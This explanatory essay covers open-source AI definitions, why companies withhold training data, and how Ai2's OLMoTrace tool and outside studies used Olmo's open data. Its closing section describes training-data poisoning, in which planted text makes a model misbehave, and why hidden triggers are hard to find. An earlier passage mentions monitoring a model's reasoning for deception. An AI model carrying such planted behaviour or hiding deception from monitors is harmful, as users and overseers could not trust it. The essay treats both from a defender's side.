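The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights and the full code for training and running the system, on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it. They don't have to release all the training data, but they must describe it in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", and say where to get any data that is publicly available or for sale.

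The organisation reasoned that the law sometimes forbids sharing data, as with medical records. If the definition had required developers to release all training data, no model trained on such records could qualify, even if everything else about it was open. Critics such as Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy replied that the definition eroded the meaning of "open source", because open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, and a description of the training data isn't enough to rebuild a model.

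The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a model's source code. People who want to adapt a model to a new task usually start from its weights, so for them the weights serve as the source code. Someone who wants to know why the model has a certain bias, or how it would have turned out without certain documents, needs the training data. Ai2's *More than open* sides with the second group. It calls access to pre-training data a "must have" for understanding how a model behaves and says a scientific approach is impossible without it, much as Lebrecht had argued.

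Hanna Hajishirzi applied this standard to OpenAI in August 2025, when the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In a statement to GeekWire, she welcomed the release but said it raised the "unresolved debate over what constitutes meaningful openness in AI". She called for the kind of full release that Ai2 makes. OpenAI had described the models' internal structure in detail but said only that the training data focused on science and technology subjects, coding and general knowledge.

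That falls far short of the Open Source Initiative's definition too. The two standards differ over whether a developer must release the training data or can describe them thoroughly, and most open-weight developers do neither. OpenAI did, however, choose not to train the models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, in the hope that researchers could watch that reasoning for signs of deception. This may help outsiders monitor a model even without its training data.

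### Why weights may be enough, and why companies withhold data

Most people who download a model want to use it. A hospital that wants to summarise patient notes on its own computers needs the weights and a suitable licence. It can then test the model on its own notes, fine-tune it and keep using it even if the developer goes out of business. It doesn't need several trillion tokens of web text, and it would be right to choose an open-weight model that made fewer mistakes than a fully open one. Ai2 made a similar choice when it built its largest Molmo model on Qwen.

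The hospital could still benefit from training data it never reads. Few users of open-source software examine the code, but they gain when somebody else finds a flaw in it. With an open-weight model, independent researchers can't check the training data. How much the hospital loses depends on what those checks would find and whether testing the model would have found it anyway.

Publishing the data is also a lot of work. The web text behind Dolma 3 comes to 36.5 trillion bytes before compression. In August 2026, Ai2 announced that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, would give it nearly two petabytes of storage, more than 50 times that amount. Few groups could afford to repeat the training, and searching a dataset this large takes special tools such as OLMoTrace.

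The legal risks are harder to reduce with money. A court might accept that training on a copyrighted book is fair use and still object to a developer giving copies of it to everyone. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had Books3, a public training dataset of nearly 200,000 books, taken offline. Publishers who license their archives to an AI company are also unlikely to let the company release them publicly.

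Privacy is a further problem, because web crawlers pick up documents that nobody meant to publish. When Ai2 collected academic PDFs for Olmo 3, it used other models to look for material such as bank statements and government identity numbers, and removed 4.9% of the documents it checked. This screening will have missed some private information, and Ai2 can't recall copies of the dataset that people have already downloaded. A company that keeps its dataset private can at least delete a document containing personal information before the next training run, although a model that has already memorised it may still output it.

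These are good reasons to hold back particular books, licensed archives or personal records, but they don't explain why a company would describe its entire dataset in a single phrase. It could list its public sources, say how it filtered them and report how much of the data it had licensed, without releasing the data itself. Companies probably don't do this largely because rivals would learn something from it.

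## What open training data has made possible: OLMoTrace and later studies

In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, which shows within seconds where wording in an OLMo model's answer also occurs in that model's training data. The tool fits what Lebrecht had told Runtime a year earlier, that explaining a model's behaviour requires its data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Lebrecht is a co-author, listed under "Advising" in its contributions with six others, including Farhadi and Hajishirzi. Liu and colleagues won the Best Demo award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

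### How OLMoTrace works

For the 32B version of OLMo 2, OLMoTrace searches the model's entire training data, which is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of it for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 builds an index in advance. This index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. To find a phrase, a program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs earlier or later, discards the other half, and repeats. Searching a trillion entries this way takes about 40 steps.

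The tool then works through an answer in five steps:

1. Starting from each token, it looks up the rest of the answer in the index. The whole remainder will hardly ever be there, but one of the two entries next to the place where it would belong shares the longest opening stretch with it. One search therefore finds the longest match. The tool ignores matches that run past the end of a sentence, cut a word in half or lie inside a longer match.
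2. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches. Their number is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, so an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's tests, keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing many words with the question and answer, especially rare ones. Stronger colours mark the more relevant results.

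In the second step, the tool scores each match by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and keeps those with the lowest scores. In the following invented example, each word is one token, and a 20-token answer contains two matches of equal length, of which the tool can keep only one.

| Match | Word frequencies | Product |
|---|---|---|
| one of the most | 1/300 × 1/40 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 | 1 in 240 million |
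| the retired lighthouse keeper | 1/20 × 1/20,000 × 1/500,000 × 1/100,000 | 1 in 20 quadrillion |

The tool keeps the phrase about the lighthouse keeper, because the other phrase might appear in millions of documents, none of them much use to a reader. Longer matches also tend to score lower, since every extra word multiplies the product by another fraction. The product treats words as if they occurred independently, so it isn't the phrase's true probability, but the tool uses it only to rank matches. Liu and colleagues first kept the longest matches. When they switched to this score, the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant rose from 57.1% to 64.3%.

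The OLMoTrace team tested the tool on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of its models. The first three steps, which need the most computing, took 4.46 seconds on average. To check relevance, a human expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same scale were slightly lower but mostly matched the expert's on which documents were better, so the team used GPT-4o to tune the tool. Its ratings for the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five.

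Only 55.1% of those top-five documents scored 2 or 3, so nearly half were off topic or too general to be of much use. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the final version. The ratings measure whether a document is on the same topic as the answer, which is easier to judge than whether the model learned anything from it.

### Checking facts and finding sources

When OLMo dated Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in OLMo's training data. A reader could open one of the matching documents and follow a link to its source web page. This makes checking a fact easier, but the page may be wrong, and the model may have learned the mistake there. If ten pages had copied the same error from each other, they would look like strong confirmation.

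In a second example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match is good evidence that the model didn't invent the phrase, but the model could easily have learned it from another source, since the line comes from a popular film and many people have quoted it.

The third example is a competition mathematics problem that OLMo answered correctly. One step of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the post-training data. The model might have memorised that line, or it might have learned the general formula and applied it, since any student who writes the formula out in full will produce much the same line.

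Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. The tool also misses any source that the model has paraphrased. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, says exact matching is good at detecting memorised facts but weak on translation, poetry and reasoning, where a match doesn't explain how the model combined its sources. Users can see text that went into the model, but not how training turned it into an answer. Farhadi was therefore too generous when he told reporters, in remarks GeekWire published at the launch, that OLMoTrace turned "a black box to a glass box".

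*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo 2's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little verbatim overlap with the training data. Of that overlap, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning before them, which would explain some of the gap, but tracing the wording still provided very little evidence of why the model decided as it did.

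Ai2 has found a more practical use for OLMoTrace. Jiacheng Liu told VentureBeat that while building OLMo 2, the team used it to discover that "some of the post-training data was not good". Any company could do the same with its own data without publishing it.

### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Researchers have a stricter test of whether a document mattered, which is to train the model again without it and see how much the answer changes. For question i and document j, the influence is

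‖fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θ₋ⱼ)‖

where θ stands for the model's weights, θ₋ⱼ for the weights it would have had without document j, and fᵢ for its response to the question. Retraining a large model for each document is out of the question, so researchers estimate the result. They calculate the direction in which training on the document would push the weights, and the direction that would make the answer more likely. If the two point the same way, the document probably helped to produce the answer. Better estimates also take account of how changes to different weights interact, but this requires much more computing.

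Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared such estimates with BM25, the formula OLMoTrace uses for its final ranking. They ranked 100,000 training documents by both methods for each of 100 prompts. For a small version of OLMo 2, the two lists of the top 100 documents overlapped by 11% on average. Unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.1%, so text similarity captures some of what influences an answer, but the two methods usually point to different documents. For a question about opening locked doors, BM25 ranked an irrelevant document about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, third, while the influence method ranked it 9,772nd.

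Influence estimates are far from a perfect standard either, because results depend heavily on which estimate is used. When Anders and colleagues used one that takes less computation, its agreement with BM25 fell from 11% to 1%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting results from tests in which researchers already know which documents support a fact. BM25 beats the influence methods in some tests and loses in others.

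Estimating influence is also slow. One prompt over 100,000 documents took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. At that rate, the same processors would need more than three and a half years to cover all 3.2 billion documents. Anders and colleagues suggest using a quick text search to find candidates and the slower method to rank them. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used a similar approach to study why models sound confident. It worked mainly with OLMo and Llama models because the training data for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are private.

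Other researchers have tried to find sources that a model has altered. In computer code, renaming a few variables is enough to break up an exact match. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, first use a small model to find the 100 pieces of code most similar to a fragment, then compare them with it in detail using a plagiarism-detection method. On fragments of 60 tokens or more with some names changed, combining the two steps outperformed the plagiarism-detection method alone by up to 5.4%. The researchers cut these fragments from known files and changed the names themselves, so it is still unclear how well the method works on code written by a model. It also requires access to the training data.

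### The studies Ai2 cites

Open data has uses beyond text search. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026) cites outside research on demographic bias in medicine, models' knowledge cutoffs, inflated benchmark scores and reasoning about drug names. Ai2 wrote there that "in all of these cases, a fully open model was essential". That is true of the benchmark study, but the work on knowledge cutoffs and drug names needed open data for only some of its findings, and the work on medical bias did not need it.

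Ai2 identified the studies by institution and subject, and the one on medical bias appears to be *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had the first OLMo write 1,000 short descriptions of patients with each of two diseases. Women made up 98% of the sarcoidosis patients it described, compared with about 64% of actual patients in the United States. For multiple sclerosis, the shares were 94% and about 76%.

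Next they looked for where the model represents a patient's gender. They recorded its internal values as it processed "The patient is Male" and copied some of them into the model as it processed a request for a patient description. When they doubled the values copied into one middle layer, every patient it described was a man. They then removed the gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and applied the same technique. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when they made it treat the patient as female rather than male. The gap between Black and white patients was 8.25 points, though it varied considerably with the wording of the question.

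Ahsan and colleagues chose OLMo because they could not access GPT-4's internals. Their experiments used OLMo's weights but not its training data, so any capable open-weight model would have worked. The data might have helped them investigate whether the medical texts OLMo learned from also overrepresent women among patients with these diseases, but they did not pursue that question.

The study of knowledge cutoffs is probably *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). Developers often give a date after which a model has no information. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023, and measured which month's versions each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model from another group, had a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data but was best at predicting versions from 2019. Someone who relied on its official cutoff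 could get information years out of date.

Cheng and colleagues point out that this test works without any training data, but they needed the data to explain the result. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens from several public datasets and found that recent collections of web pages contain many old pages, and that the usual methods for removing duplicates miss copies with small differences. OLMo was one of eight model families in the study, so the credit for this finding belongs to open data in general more than to Ai2.

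The benchmark study is the strongest of the four for Ai2's purposes. Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching strings of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same problems as the tests in different words. They used software that compares passages by meaning to search all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, then had a Gemini model judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in a harder test from the competition site CodeForces. No standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

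They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports Olmo's scores, in the data for the final stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on that half and on the half they had held back. Its score on a separate test with detective stories barely changed, which suggests it had learned to do MuSR rather than to reason better in general. But this is weak evidence, because Olmo's score on the detective stories was close to chance before the training. Similar training on MBPP, a programming test, also raised the score on another programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model may have picked up some broader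 skill in that case.

The researchers repeated the MuSR experiment with only as many duplicates as they estimated would occur naturally, about 4 in every 10,000 examples for each test question. Olmo and two Qwen models still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-back half than models trained without the duplicates. Part of Olmo's advantage arose because the version trained without them got worse during training.

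The Qwen results show that researchers can measure the effect of duplicates with weights alone. But they needed Olmo's data to find out how many duplicates a real training dataset contains and to choose a realistic number for the experiment. Lebrecht argued for this kind of outside scrutiny, and it led to a correction. It also put Ai2 at a disadvantage. Closed models may well have the same problem or a worse one, but nobody outside the companies can check. Spiesberger and colleagues warned readers not to assume that Olmo was unusual, since that would give developers a reason to hide their data.

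*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models have learned about individual medicines or rely on the endings of their names. Many models treated the nonexistent drug "dimicillin" as an antibiotic because it shares its ending with real ones such as ampicillin. The team then tested 653 real drugs by replacing the beginning of the name, the ending or both with invented syllables. Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real and 0.1 when the whole name is made up. The ending then accounts for (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug.

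In a multiple-choice test, Olmo 3 relied mainly on the ending of the name for 120 drugs and on the full name for 115. For most of the others, it did not reliably treat the real name differently from a made-up one. Relying on the ending can produce dangerous errors. When asked about the experimental cancer drug seliciclib, Olmo described trials and results of other drugs ending in "-ciclib".

Mo and colleagues tested ten models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI. They repeated their main analysis of Olmo on an open-weight Qwen model, since that analysis required only the weights. They also counted how often each drug name occurred in Olmo's training data, which ranged from never to more than a million times. Olmo was more likely to depend on the full name for drugs that occurred often, and on the ending for rarer ones. The correlations were weak, at around 0.2, but they support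 a plausible explanation that nobody could have tested on Qwen. Using Olmo's checkpoints, they also found that the model learns about endings early in training and about individual drugs later.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a more recent study, depends on most of what Ai2 releases. It draws 4,442 groups of prompts from real examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. When the model shows a bias, the researchers can check whether it was there before fine-tuning and read the examples that might have caused it. With an open-weight model, they could only compare the versions before and after fine-tuning, and only if the developer had released both.

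### Google Cloud and the risk of poisoned data

Ai2 has also presented open data as a selling point for governments. In April 2025, it announced that Google Cloud, which had supplied the computing for the largest OLMo 2 model, would offer OLMo, Tülu and Molmo to its customers, along with their datasets and training recipes. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, told Fortune that many government customers were wary of AI models unless they could see all the training data. Kahn (2025), in *Google Cloud moves deeper into open source AI with Ai2 partnership*, reported that these customers were worried about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave. He wrote that publishing the data allows governments to inspect it for planted material.

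Governments can inspect the training data, but they might not find anything. If investigators already know the phrase an attacker used, they can use an index like OLMoTrace's to locate every copy in seconds. But a skilled attacker will plant text that looks ordinary, so investigators won't know what to search for. Even though Spiesberger and colleagues knew which test questions they were looking for, they needed two days on eight powerful processors just to prepare Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data for the search. Neither Kahn nor Ai2's announcement mentions a government that has carried out an inspection.

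Open data would probably help more after something had gone wrong. If a model suddenly revealed private information in response to an odd phrase, investigators could search the data for that phrase and see what surrounded it. Ai2 (2025) reported that Dahut, at Google's conference that week, praised OLMoTrace because "we can now trace the data all the way back to its source". That could be true for a poisoned document with distinctive wording.

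Farhadi told Kahn that openness would eventually make models more secure, as it had done for the Linux operating system, because more people could find and fix the flaws. But programmers can usually fix a flaw in Linux by correcting the faulty lines and sending out an update, whereas a poisoned model needs retraining, and copies people have already downloaded would keep the flaw.
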